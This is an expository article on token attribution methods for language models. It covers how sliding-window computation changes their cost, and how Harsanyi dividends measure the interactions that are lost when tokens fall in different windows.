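# Sliding-window token attribution for long contexts, and what it loses when interactions cross window boundaries

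## What does token attribution compute, and why is it expensive on long inputs?

Token attribution methods explain an output of a language model by scoring how much each input token contributed to it. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. People who write prompts use the scores to find out which words matter, and people who debug models use them to trace a wrong answer to the passage behind it.

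Token attribution takes very little compute on a prompt of a few dozen tokens. With thousands of tokens, many methods become too slow or run out of memory. One remedy is to compute the scores inside overlapping windows of a few hundred tokens and then merge them, but two tokens that matter only in combination may never appear in the same window. How serious this is depends on which score one computes and on which part of its computation or memory use the windows reduce.

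One test prompt in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, is mostly a rambling passage about a weekend on an island off the coast of Maine. A sentence somewhere in the middle gives "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin, and the prompt ends by asking for the password. The model answers "Yin". Since the names are made up, the model cannot know the answer from its training, so a good attribution puts its weight on the sentence with the password, the question and any opening instructions, and almost none on the passage about the island.

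### Turning an answer into a number

Every method needs a number to explain, and this number is the target. For a single generated token $x_T$ the usual choice is its log-probability given everything before it:

$$f(x) = \log P(x_T \mid x_{<T})$$

Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply while their logarithms add. For an answer of several tokens, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) sums the log-probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) averages them, which keeps long and short answers on the same scale. When a provider returns text without probabilities, the latter paper measures how similar the new answer is to the original.

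Let $v(S)$ be the value of the target when the tokens in $S$ are present and all the others are masked. Tokens can be masked in several ways. Monteiro Paes and colleagues drop the text, which moves everything after it to a new position. Pramanik and colleagues list other options, including replacing the token with a zero vector, an average embedding (an embedding is the vector that represents a token inside the model) or a special placeholder. None of these is neutral, so a score always measures a token's contribution relative to whatever replaced it.

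### Four ways to score a token

Leave-one-out masking is the most direct. Hide token $i$, keep everything else, and record how far the target falls:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all} \setminus i)$$

Masking "Yin" in the secret sentence should make the answer "Yin" far less likely, while masking "earplugs" should change almost nothing. Pramanik and colleagues use a variant that measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the whole next-token distributions before and after masking. Under that variant, a token can get a high score if masking it only redistributes probability among unlikely answers and the probability of "Yin" stays exactly the same.

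Gradient times input replaces masking with calculus. If $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the score is

$$\text{GI}_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(x)$$

One backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all tokens, but a gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient and the score at 2 are both zero.

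Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

For text, they recommend all-zero embeddings as the baseline. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline. This property is called completeness. In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Pramanik and colleagues object that integrated gradients can also return zero, when the whole line lies in a flat region. In their example, the output is zero at both ends of the line, so there is no difference to explain and zero is the correct answer for that baseline. The example does show how much the scores depend on the baseline.

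The Shapley value, borrowed from the theory of cost sharing, averages a token's marginal contribution over all $N!$ orders in which one could add $N$ tokens to an empty input:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup i) - v(S)\big]$$

These scores disagree, sometimes badly. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Working out the other two scores on the same function gives:

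| Score | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues think it somewhat subjective to prefer one division of credit over another, which seems right. Leave-one-out is also not wrong to assign a total of 2 points for a change of 1, because each input is necessary.

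### When two tokens act together

The disagreement comes from interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. For two tokens A and B it is a difference of four terms:

$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{none})$$

In the example of the minimum, neither input has an effect alone, so $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ and the entire effect is interaction. Leave-one-out counts it twice, once for each input, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Interactions can also be negative. Suppose the Hagazin prompt gave the password in two places, each sufficient by itself. Then $v(AB)$, $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ all have the same high value, so the interaction is negative. Hiding either copy changes nothing, so leave-one-out scores both at zero. If no tokens interacted, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and the Shapley value would agree exactly, provided they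 used the same baseline.

The formula does not specify which other tokens are present. In "not very bad", an example from *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020), the joint effect of "very" and "bad" depends on whether "not" is there. Averaging over every possible combination of other tokens would account for this fully, but it is infeasible. The paper instead uses two combinations, one with all the other tokens present and one with all of them at the baseline, and squares the difference in each case before averaging. This shortcut assumes that real and baseline tokens do not combine to produce interactions of their own.

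Tsang and colleagues also derive the four-term difference as the discrete form of a mixed partial derivative, and this is the link to the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the target with respect to the token embeddings. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in token $i$'s embedding when one unmasks it. Expand the four terms to second order, and everything that involves only one of the two tokens cancels:

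$$I(i,j) \approx \Delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \Delta_j$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the off-diagonal block of the Hessian for tokens $i$ and $j$, and the diagonal block $H_{ii}$ describes the curvature with respect to token $i$ alone. The approximation is accurate only near the point where the Hessian is computed, and masking a token moves the input far from that point, so a small $H_{ij}$ there does not prove that the two tokens never interact.

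Nobody builds this matrix for a real model. With 2,048 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, it would have about $7 \times 10^{13}$ entries and take up about 140 terabytes in 16-bit precision. A Hessian-vector product avoids building it. We take the gradient, form its dot product with a fixed vector $u$, and differentiate again. The result is $Hu$, which takes a small multiple of the compute needed for one gradient. If $u$ is nonzero only at token $i$, the product contains information about token $i$'s interactions with every other token.

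Pramanik and colleagues estimate curvature this way, with random vectors, but their formula places the random vector on token $i$'s block and then keeps only that block of the result. It therefore measures the diagonal block and discards interactions with other tokens. Their theoretical appendix defines the same score over the full row of blocks, including the interactions, so the estimator does not match the definition.

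### Attention rollout and AOPC

A different and cheaper kind of estimate uses the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one in a given layer. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual recipe: average the attention matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ of each layer over its heads, mix it half and half with the identity matrix to account for the information that bypasses attention, and multiply through the layers:

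$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The product includes indirect routes. If the last position gives weight 0.5 to a middle token in layer 2, and the middle token gives weight 0.6 to an early one in layer 1, both weights are halved and the route adds 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 to the early token's total. A window that excludes the middle token omits this contribution.

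Rollout is only approximate. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of the exact evolution of the model's internal states. Rollout also ignores the output distribution, so it gives the input tokens the same scores whether the answer being explained is "Yin" or any other candidate at the same position. *AtMan* (2023) reports the resulting gap on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, where rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1 and AtMan's attention-masking method reached 73.7. The comparison somewhat disadvantages rollout, which came from models that classify text and had to be adapted to models that generate it. Pramanik and colleagues use rollout only as a gate, multiplying their other scores by it to exclude tokens with no attention path to the target.

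To compare methods, researchers mostly rely on deletion. Delete the highest-scored tokens first and watch the target; if the scores are good, it should drop fast. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) condenses this to one figure, in its common form the average drop over $K$ deletion steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ deletions. Higher is better. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust such tests, because mutilated inputs are unlike anything in the training data and the output may fall for that reason alone. The scale also needs care. On LongRA, a dataset of related words separated by distracting sentences, Pramanik and colleagues report deletion AOPC between 0.52 for integrated gradients and 0.60 for HETA, with every other method in between. A loss of 0.04 is therefore half the distance from worst to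 best. They list no random ranking, so one cannot tell how much of the 0.52 any deletion order would have earned.

The Hagazin prompt allows a check without deletion because the experimenter already knows which text should receive the weight. Zhang and colleagues tested seven methods on LLaMA-2-7B and found that accuracy fell steeply beyond about 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, more than 90% of the total score could land on irrelevant text, partly because tiny scores on thousands of distractors add up. Even so, long inputs make attribution less accurate as well as requiring more computation, so a full-length attribution is not automatically the ground truth for judging a windowed one.

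### Counting the cost

The methods scale very differently with the input length $N$:

| Computation | Count | N = 2,048 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, backward passes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, backward passes | 20–300 | 20–300 | 20–300 |
| Leave-one-out, masked passes | N | 2,048 | 100,000 |
| Shapley value, passes per sampled order | N | 2,048 | 100,000 |
| Exact Shapley value, subsets | 2^N | about 10^616 | about 10^30,103 |
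| Pairwise interactions, pairs | N(N−1)/2 | 2,096,128 | 4,999,950,000 |

At one masked pass per second, leave-one-out on 2,048 tokens takes 34 minutes, and testing all pairs takes 24 days. For 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, those times rise to 28 hours and 158 years. Tsang and colleagues point out that the four-term differences share most of their terms, so each pair needs about one new pass instead of four, but the number of passes still grows quadratically. Approximate methods can also need many passes. LIME and SHAP, two popular techniques, fit a simple model to many randomly masked inputs, and *AtMan* gives a figure of several hundred thousand passes for them.

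Token attribution makes four separate demands on computing resources, and windowing may reduce one without reducing another. The number of passes accounts for most of the computation in leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values. The length of each pass also matters. Doubling the input doubles the number of masked passes and more than doubles the computation in each, because attention compares every token with all earlier ones. The number of token pairs matters only when measuring interactions. Peak memory, the most data the computer must hold at once, determines whether the computation can run at all.

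Published timings do not always reflect these counts. Pramanik and colleagues report 1,280 seconds per 1,000 examples for full HETA at 2,048 tokens, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA A100 processor. Their algorithm masks every token in turn. A forward pass needs roughly two operations per parameter per token, so the masking alone needs about 5 × 10^16 operations per example. An A100 would take about 160 seconds to do this at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, but the reported time is 1.3 seconds per example. Reusing the computation for the text before each masked token would save only about half the work. Perhaps the code masks only a sample of the tokens, or the reported time excludes the masking. Either way, the reported time is a poor guide to how long N masked passes take.

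Methods with a single backward pass take only a few times as long as processing the prompt, but they need much more memory than ordinary generation. A backward pass works from the last layer to the first and needs the intermediate results of every layer for every token, which ordinary generation can mostly discard as it goes. For a model with 32 layers and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, storing one 16-bit vector per token per layer takes about 0.5 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens and 26 gigabytes at 100,000, and real models keep several such vectors. Storing fewer results and recomputing the rest saves memory but takes more time. Cutting the input into short, separate pieces would also save memory, but it would require many backward passes instead of one.

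## How are attributions computed in windows, and what does that save?

Researchers use "windowing" for at least four different computations. In one, the model reads only a piece of the text at a time. In the others, it reads the whole text on every pass, except for whatever is masked, and the windows only determine which tokens, pairs or blocks get a score.

With windows of W = 512 tokens and a stride of s = 256, an input of N = 2,048 tokens has (N − W)/s + 1 = 7 windows. Pramanik and colleagues use these sizes for HETA on long inputs. Each window starts 256 tokens after the previous one and shares 256 tokens with it. The first 256 and last 256 tokens of the input are each in one window, and the other 1,536 are in two.

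| Design | What the model reads | What gets a score | Where the target sits | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated windows | One window, often with the question and answer added | Each token in the window | At the end of every window | 1.8 million |
| Full-context windows | The whole input | Each token in the window | In its original place | 4.2 million |
| Pairs within a window | The whole input | Pairs of tokens that share a window | In its original place | 1.5 billion |
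| Block masking | The whole input with one window hidden | The window as a unit | In its original place | 14,000 |

The last column adds up the lengths of all the masked passes. For comparison, ordinary leave-one-out masking without windows also processes 4.2 million tokens.

### Isolated windows

The simplest design treats each window as a complete input. The model reads 512 tokens, the attribution method scores them, and the process repeats for the next window. Leave-one-out, gradients and Shapley values all work on a window without modification.

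Windows make the target awkward to score, because the answer comes after the last token of the full prompt and so directly follows only the last window. One solution is to copy the question and the answer to the end of every window. If the Hagazin prompt were 2,048 tokens long, the sentence with the password would typically fall in two of the seven windows, and the scores there would explain why the model answers "Yin". In the other five windows, the model would have no way to find the password, so the scores would explain only why one made-up name is slightly more or less likely than another.

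Another solution is to explain a different output. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) does this to shorten prompts before they are sent to a large language model. It scores the tokens with a single BERT, a small model with 110 million parameters that encodes text but does not generate it. BERT can read at most 512 tokens, so longer prompts are split into chunks of sentences. One of the two scoring methods, GlobEnc, combines attention rollout with the lengths of the vectors that attention passes on. The other, DecompX, also follows each token's contribution through the feed-forward layers. *FrugalPrompt* then keeps the highest-scoring 50, 60 or 80% of tokens in their original order, so a film review might shrink to "movie good liked much".

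Windows are necessary here because BERT has no full-length attribution to approximate. The scores also explain BERT's output, which may depend on different tokens than the large model's answer does. That is acceptable for a rough filter, but someone debugging the large model would need scores from that model. A single ranking for a long prompt is valid only if scores from different chunks are on the same scale.

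For leave-one-out, isolated windows save a lot. Masking every token in every window takes 3,584 passes instead of 2,048, but each pass is only a quarter as long:

$$\frac{7 \times 512 \times 512}{2{,}048 \times 2{,}048} = \frac{1{,}835{,}008}{4{,}194{,}304} \approx 44\%$$

Copying a 64-token question and answer into every window raises this to about 48%. The saving grows with the input, because the number of tokens processed grows with the square of N in full-length masking but only in proportion to N in windowed masking. For an input of 100,000 tokens, masking within 390 windows processes about 1% of the tokens that full-length masking would.

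Methods that need only one pass gain much less from windowing. One plain pass over all seven windows reads 3,584 tokens, 75% more than one pass over the full input, because the model reads most of the text twice. At 100,000 tokens, the excess is almost 100%. Shorter passes save some attention work, but for a model with GPT-J's dimensions, attention accounts for only about 4% of the operations at 2,048 tokens, so the windows still take about 70% more compute. At 100,000 tokens, attention would take about twice as many operations as everything else combined, and the windows would take roughly 30% less compute than one full pass.

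The main reason to use isolated windows with gradients is to save memory. In the earlier example, storing one vector per token per layer took 0.5 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens and 26 gigabytes for 100,000. A 512-token window needs about 0.13 gigabytes, however long the whole text is.

Most tokens get two scores, which are usually averaged. Adding them would give tokens in the middle of the text twice the weight of tokens at the ends. One could also keep only the score from the window where the token is closer to the centre. With these sizes, every token except those near the ends of the text would have at least 127 neighbours on each side.

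The two scores can differ for reasons that have little to do with the text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) used isolated windows to measure how much credit a position gets regardless of which word is in it. A ten-word window moved over eight texts one word at a time, so that each word passed through all ten positions. Four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, predicted the next token after every window. The scores came from layer conductance, a method related to integrated gradients that measures how much of the effect passes through each position at a given layer.

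Ordinary windowed attribution averages over windows to get one score per token. Rahimi and colleagues instead normalised the scores in each window to sum to 1 and averaged over words to get one score per position. The resulting profiles barely changed from text to text, with correlations above 0.99, even when they scrambled the words. Later positions got more credit, and the effect grew in deeper layers. Some of this is built into the measure, since only the last position's state in the final layer feeds the prediction. But if a similar bias holds in longer windows, a token near the end of one window will score higher there than near the start of the next, and averaging will only partly even this out. They tested windows of 10 and 50 words, and windows of 512 tokens may behave differently.

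Their windows also increase the computation required. A 1,000-word text requires 991 windows, which add up to almost 10,000 words to process, and Rahimi and colleagues note that every window takes a forward and a backward pass for every layer. This is fine for measuring positional bias in short contexts, but it would not make attribution more efficient.

### Full-context windows

In this design, the model reads all 2,048 tokens on every pass, and the target stays in its original position. The window only determines which 512 tokens are scored at a time.

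With leave-one-out, windows that don't overlap give exactly the same scores as no windows and take the same compute. Overlapping windows would mask some tokens twice, which would give the same results but raise the total from 2,048 full-length passes to 3,584. Four windows without overlap are therefore the sensible choice. They can limit how many masked copies of the input the computer holds at once, though a smaller batch would do the same.

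In a model that reads from left to right, computing gradients for only 512 embeddings at a time saves memory for windows near the end of the text, but it doesn't lower peak memory. The tokens in a late window don't affect earlier positions, so the backward pass can treat those positions as constants. But the first window's tokens can affect the target through any later position, so the computer must keep the intermediate results for the entire input or recompute them.

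Full-context windows therefore preserve the scores but save very little. A reported speed-up from windows suggests that the model did not process the whole text on every pass, or that the method skipped something else.

### Pairs within a window

Windows can also limit which interactions one measures. The model reads the whole input with the target in place, but one computes the four-term difference $I(i,j)$ only for pairs of tokens that share a window. A pair that appears in two windows needs measuring only once. To get token scores from these interactions, one can give each token half of every interaction it takes part in, as the Shapley value does when all interactions are between pairs.

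Whether two tokens share a window depends mainly on their distance. Number the tokens from 0, so that the windows start at positions 0, s, 2s and so on, and take two tokens at positions $i$ and $i + \delta$. If any window contains both, the last window that starts at or before $i$ does. Suppose it starts $r$ tokens before $i$, where $r$ is between 0 and s − 1. Its last token is W − 1 tokens after its start, so it contains the second token exactly when

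$$r + \delta \le W - 1$$

In the worst case $r = s - 1$, and the condition becomes $\delta \le W - s$. In the best case $r = 0$, and it becomes $\delta \le W - 1$. The coverage rule is therefore that pairs at most $W - s$ apart always share a window, and pairs $W$ or more apart never do. Pairs at distances in between share a window for a fraction $(W - \delta)/s$ of the first token's possible positions. The chance is higher near the end of the text, because no later window starts there. With $W = 512$ and $s = 256$, two tokens 256 apart always share a window, two tokens 384 apart do so half the time, and two tokens 512 apart never do.

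To count the pairs, add up those in each window and subtract the ones counted twice. Seven windows contain 130,816 pairs each, and each of the six overlaps contains 32,640:

$$7 \times 130{,}816 - 6 \times 32{,}640 = 719{,}872$$

The windows contain about 34% of the 2,096,128 pairs in the input. At one pass per pair and one pass per second, testing only these takes about 8 days instead of 24. For 100,000 tokens, the windows contain 38 million of the 5 billion pairs, or about 0.8%, and the time falls from 158 years to about 15 months. The share keeps falling as the text gets longer because the number of later tokens that share a window with each token stays at about 384.

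A smaller stride helps less than one might hope. For the 2,048-token input:

| Stride | Windows | Tokens read in one plain pass, relative to the full input | Tokens processed by isolated masking, relative to full-length masking | Distance always covered | Share of pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4 | 1.00 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 256 | 7 | 1.75 | 44% | 256 | 34% |
| 128 | 13 | 3.25 | 81% | 384 | 39% |
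| 64 | 25 | 6.25 | 156% | 448 | 41% |

With a stride of 64, masking inside isolated windows takes more computation than masking the full input, and 59% of the token pairs still never appear in the same window. Even a stride of one token would cover only 44% of pairs. Covering more distant pairs requires a larger window.

The coverage rule also applies to isolated windows, with more serious consequences. When the model reads the whole input, leaving out a pair only means that its interaction isn't measured. In isolated windows, the model never processes the two tokens together, so the individual scores change too.

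Restricting the pairs to those within a window saves storage, because the part of each Hessian-vector product outside the window can be discarded. It does not reduce the compute, because a single product already involves the whole input.

### Block masking

Block masking hides all 512 tokens of a window at once, leaves the other 1,536 in place and records how far the target falls. This takes seven full-length passes, plus one on the unmasked input. The score applies to the block as a whole, and dividing it by 512 would give every token the same score without showing which ones mattered. Overlapping blocks give a little more resolution. If masking either of two neighbouring blocks causes a large drop, the 256 tokens they share may be responsible, but the drops could also come from important tokens in both outer halves.

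The joint effect of a block is usually different from the sum of its tokens' leave-one-out scores. Raiyan and colleagues define the effect $f(D)$ of deleting a set of tokens $D$ as the loss after deletion minus the loss before. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer, $f(D)$ is simply the fall in the target. For two tokens,

$$f(\{i,j\}) = f(\{i\}) + f(\{j\}) + \Delta_{ij}$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the interaction when everything else is present. It has the opposite sign to $I(i,j)$, because it measures deletion and not addition. The effect of a 512-token block includes 130,816 of these pairwise terms, as well as interactions among three or more tokens.

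Raiyan and colleagues expect redundant tokens to have a negative $\Delta_{ij}$, reasoning that deleting both may do less harm than the sum of the harms from deleting each separately. This seems backwards. With two copies of the password, only deleting both destroys the answer, so $\Delta_{ij}$ is large and positive. $\Delta_{ij}$ is negative when both tokens are necessary, because deleting one leaves the other with little to contribute. Block masking is useful partly because it detects redundant tokens when one block contains both copies, whereas leave-one-out assigns them zero.

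### The HETA score

HETA multiplies a gate by a weighted sum of two other scores. For input token $i$ and target token $x_T$, the score is

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_T[i]\,\big(\beta S_i + \gamma \mathcal{I}_i\big)$$

where $M_T[i]$ is the gate, $S_i$ the curvature and $\mathcal{I}_i$ the KL divergence. Pramanik and colleagues set both weights, β and γ, to 0.5.

The gate starts from attention rollout towards the target and takes into account how much each token passes on:

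$$M_T[i] = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{l}\sum_{h} \Phi^{(l,h)}(i \to T)\,\big\|V_i^{(l,h)} W_O^{(l,h)}\big\|_1$$

Here $\Phi^{(l,h)}(i \to T)$ is the rollout weight for layer $l$ and attention head $h$. The vector $V_i^{(l,h)}$ is what the head passes on when it attends to token $i$, and the matrix $W_O^{(l,h)}$ converts that vector to the form the layer adds to its output. The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. If two tokens have the same rollout weight in a head but one's vector is three times as large, that token gets three times the credit. $Z$ normalizes the gate to sum to 1 over all tokens.

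Standard rollout averages over heads, and the paper has no formula for a rollout that keeps them separate. Presumably one takes a single head's attention in layer $l$ and rolls it out through the layers above. The gate rarely excludes any token, because ordinary attention gives every earlier token a positive weight and therefore some path to the target. The gate only makes the scores larger or smaller.

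The curvature term uses $m$ random vectors $r_k$, in which every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big\|\Pi_i H_T(\Pi_i r_k)\big\|_1$$

$\Pi_i$ selects token $i$'s block and appears on both sides of the Hessian $H_T$, so the cross-token terms drop out even without windows. For example, the function $f = xy$, where $x$ and $y$ stand for two tokens with one-dimensional embeddings, has a Hessian with zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. The estimator gives both tokens a score of 0, although all the curvature comes from their interaction. The full-row definition in the paper's appendix gives each a score of 1.

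The estimate can also differ from the appendix's definition within a single block. If $H_{ii}$ is a two-by-two block of ones, its absolute values sum to 4. The random vectors give 4 half the time and 0 the other half, because their entries can cancel, so the average is 2. The gap can be much larger in blocks with 4,096 rows and columns.

The default version for long inputs also replaces the Hessian with a rank-64 approximation, which keeps only its 64 strongest directions. Pramanik and colleagues say they compute it separately for each token's block, using a randomised factorisation. This should require at least 64 Hessian-vector products per token, so it can reduce the number of products only if the ordinary estimator uses more than 64 random vectors.

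The KL term compares the model's next-token distribution $P$ with the distribution $P^{(i)}$ after masking token $i$:

$$\mathcal{I}_i = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{P^{(i)}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose masking "Yin" in the secret sentence lowers the probability of the answer "Yin" from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the other candidates in the same proportions. The divergence is then 1.76. With a gate of 0.02 and a curvature of 0.4, the final score is 0.02 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.76), or about 0.022.

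Giving the curvature and the KL divergence equal weights does not guarantee that they have equal influence. Only the curvature depends on the scale of the embeddings, and the printed formula does not put the two on a common scale.

HETA adds up the scores for each target position in an answer of $K$ tokens, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to $K$ and becomes heavy for long outputs. Pan, Liu and colleagues point out in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that the number of operations needed to attribute a whole sequence is proportional to the square of its length. Splitting the input into windows does not reduce the number of targets.

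### What HETA's algorithm does with windows

An earlier anonymous draft, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, contains the same procedure as Algorithm 1 in the HETA paper and explains how to accumulate the results.

| Lines | Step | Text involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Embed the input, run the model once and keep the next-token distribution | Whole input |
| 4–5 | Lay out the windows and start four totals at zero for each token: gate, curvature, KL divergence and a count | None |
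| 6–7 | Take the next window and a chosen set of layers | One window |
| 8–13 | Compute the gate for the window's tokens and rescale it to sum to 1 within the window | Paths to the target, then one window |
| 14–18 | Estimate the curvature for each token in the window with $m$ random vectors | Whole input |
| 19–23 | Mask each token in the window, run the model again and compute the KL divergence | Whole input |
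| 24–27 | Add the window's results to the totals and raise the count by one | None |
| 28–32 | Divide each total by the count, combine the averages and return the scores | None |

As printed, the algorithm uses full-context windows. It masks a token in the full list of embeddings (line 20), runs the model on the full list (line 21), and uses the Hessian of the full input (line 16). Only the rescaling of the gate depends on the window, and it gives every window the same total gate, whatever the window contains.

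The overlap therefore increases the number of full-length masked passes from 2,048 to 3,584 and requires 75% more Hessian-vector products. An interior token gets the same KL divergence twice, so averaging the two values changes nothing. Averaging does make the curvature estimate less noisy, because the second window uses a fresh set of random vectors. An implementation could avoid the extra work by storing and reusing the first window's results, but it would still save nothing compared with using no windows.

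Other parts of the paper imply different designs. Pramanik and colleagues describe the long-context experiments as splitting the sequence into overlapping chunks, which sounds like isolated windows, but they don't explain where the target goes in each chunk. In their error analysis, they assume a third design, a single truncated window around the target. The model's predictions then depend only on the text in that window, and any path through a token outside it disappears. Since HETA scores only tokens before the target, such a window could cover at most the last 512 tokens of the input, and the first 1,536 would get no score.

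The amount of masking differs by a factor of 28 between these readings:

| Reading of windowed HETA | Masked passes | Tokens per pass | Total, relative to no windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No windows | 2,048 | 2,048 | 100% |
| Algorithm 1 as printed | 3,584 | 2,048 | 175% |
| Overlapping isolated chunks | 3,584 | 512 | 44% |
| One truncated window before the target | 512 | 512 | 6% |

Pramanik and colleagues report that windows cut the runtime by nearly half. That is hard to reconcile with the printed algorithm and much closer to what isolated chunks would save. The code behind the published timings could show which computation they ran. Without it, it seems most likely that they used the overlapping chunks, but the error bound applies to a different computation.

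## What is lost when tokens that act together fall in different windows?

Windows of 512 tokens with a stride of 256 leave out about two thirds of the token pairs in a 2,048-token input. This matters only if the missing pairs, or larger groups of tokens, affect the target. Cooperative game theory, the source of the Shapley value, can measure their effect exactly by treating the tokens as a team and dividing the team's result among all the groups its members could form.

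### Harsanyi dividends

Let the gain $g(S) = v(S) - v(\text{none})$ be the rise in the target when the tokens in $S$ are present, compared with an input that contains only the question. The Harsanyi dividend of a set of tokens $T$ is the part of its gain that no smaller set inside it accounts for:

$$w(T) = g(T) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq T} w(S)$$

The dividend of a single token is its gain by itself. For two tokens it is $g(ij) - g(i) - g(j)$, which equals the interaction $I(i,j)$ defined earlier. For three it is

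$$w(ijk) = g(ijk) - g(ij) - g(ik) - g(jk) + g(i) + g(j) + g(k)$$

The dividends of all subsets of $S$ sum to the gain of $S$. Some papers call these dividends Möbius coefficients.

In *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), Shapley wrote every game as a unique weighted sum of simple games, each of which has a nonzero value only when every member of a particular group is present. Harsanyi interpreted the weights as dividends in 1959 and again in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). He also showed that splitting each dividend equally among the members of its group gives the Shapley value, according to *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015).

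Three ways of scoring a token therefore differ only in how much of each dividend they count:

| Score for token i | In terms of dividends |
|---|---|
| Its gain by itself | w({i}) |
| Leave-one-out | The full dividend of every set that contains i |
| Shapley value | The dividend of every set that contains i, divided by the size of the set |

A polynomial in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) contains all three. Imagine that every other token is present at strength $t$, somewhere between 0 and 1. The marginal effect of token $i$ is then

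$$g_i(t) = \sum_{T \ni i} w(T)\, t^{|T|-1}$$

Setting $t = 0$ gives the token's gain by itself, setting $t = 1$ gives its leave-one-out score, and averaging over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives its Shapley value.

Interaction indices measure the joint contribution of a group of tokens when other tokens may also be present. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) credits the best-known one, the Shapley interaction index, to Grabisch and Roubens (1999). For a pair, the index sums $w(T)/(|T|-1)$ over every set $T$ that contains both tokens, where $w(T)$ is the set's dividend, so a set of three contributes half of its dividend. A window that contains both tokens can therefore still give the wrong index if it omits a third token that interacts with them. In "not very bad", a window that began after "not" would miss the effect of "not" on the other two words.

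*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that a set's dividend equals its "generic interaction effect", the sum of all terms in the Taylor expansion around the baseline that involve every member of the set and nothing else. For a pair, the Hessian block $H_{ij}$ gives only the lowest-order term. Pramanik and colleagues compute their Hessian at the actual input rather than at the baseline, so even that term can differ from the one in the dividend.

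### What disjoint windows leave out

Suppose the windows $W_1, \dots, W_m$ cover the input without overlapping, and let $N$ be the set of all its tokens. The full gain $g(N)$ is the sum of all the dividends. The gain of one window by itself, $g(W_k)$, is the sum of the dividends of the sets inside that window. A set that fits inside a window appears in exactly one of these sums, while a set with tokens in two or more windows appears in none of them. Subtracting gives

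$$g(N) - \sum_{k=1}^{m} g(W_k) = \sum_{T \text{ in no single window}} w(T)$$

The left side is the full effect minus the sum of the isolated-window effects. The right side is the sum of the dividends of the sets that straddle a boundary.

Dividends inside a window are exact, because computing them requires no text from outside it. If the attribution method is complete, as the Shapley value and integrated gradients are, the scores in each window add up to $g(W_k)$, and the total over all windows differs from the full effect by exactly the straddling sum. For each straddling set $T$ that contains a given token, the token's windowed Shapley value omits $w(T)/|T|$, while its windowed leave-one-out score omits all of $w(T)$.

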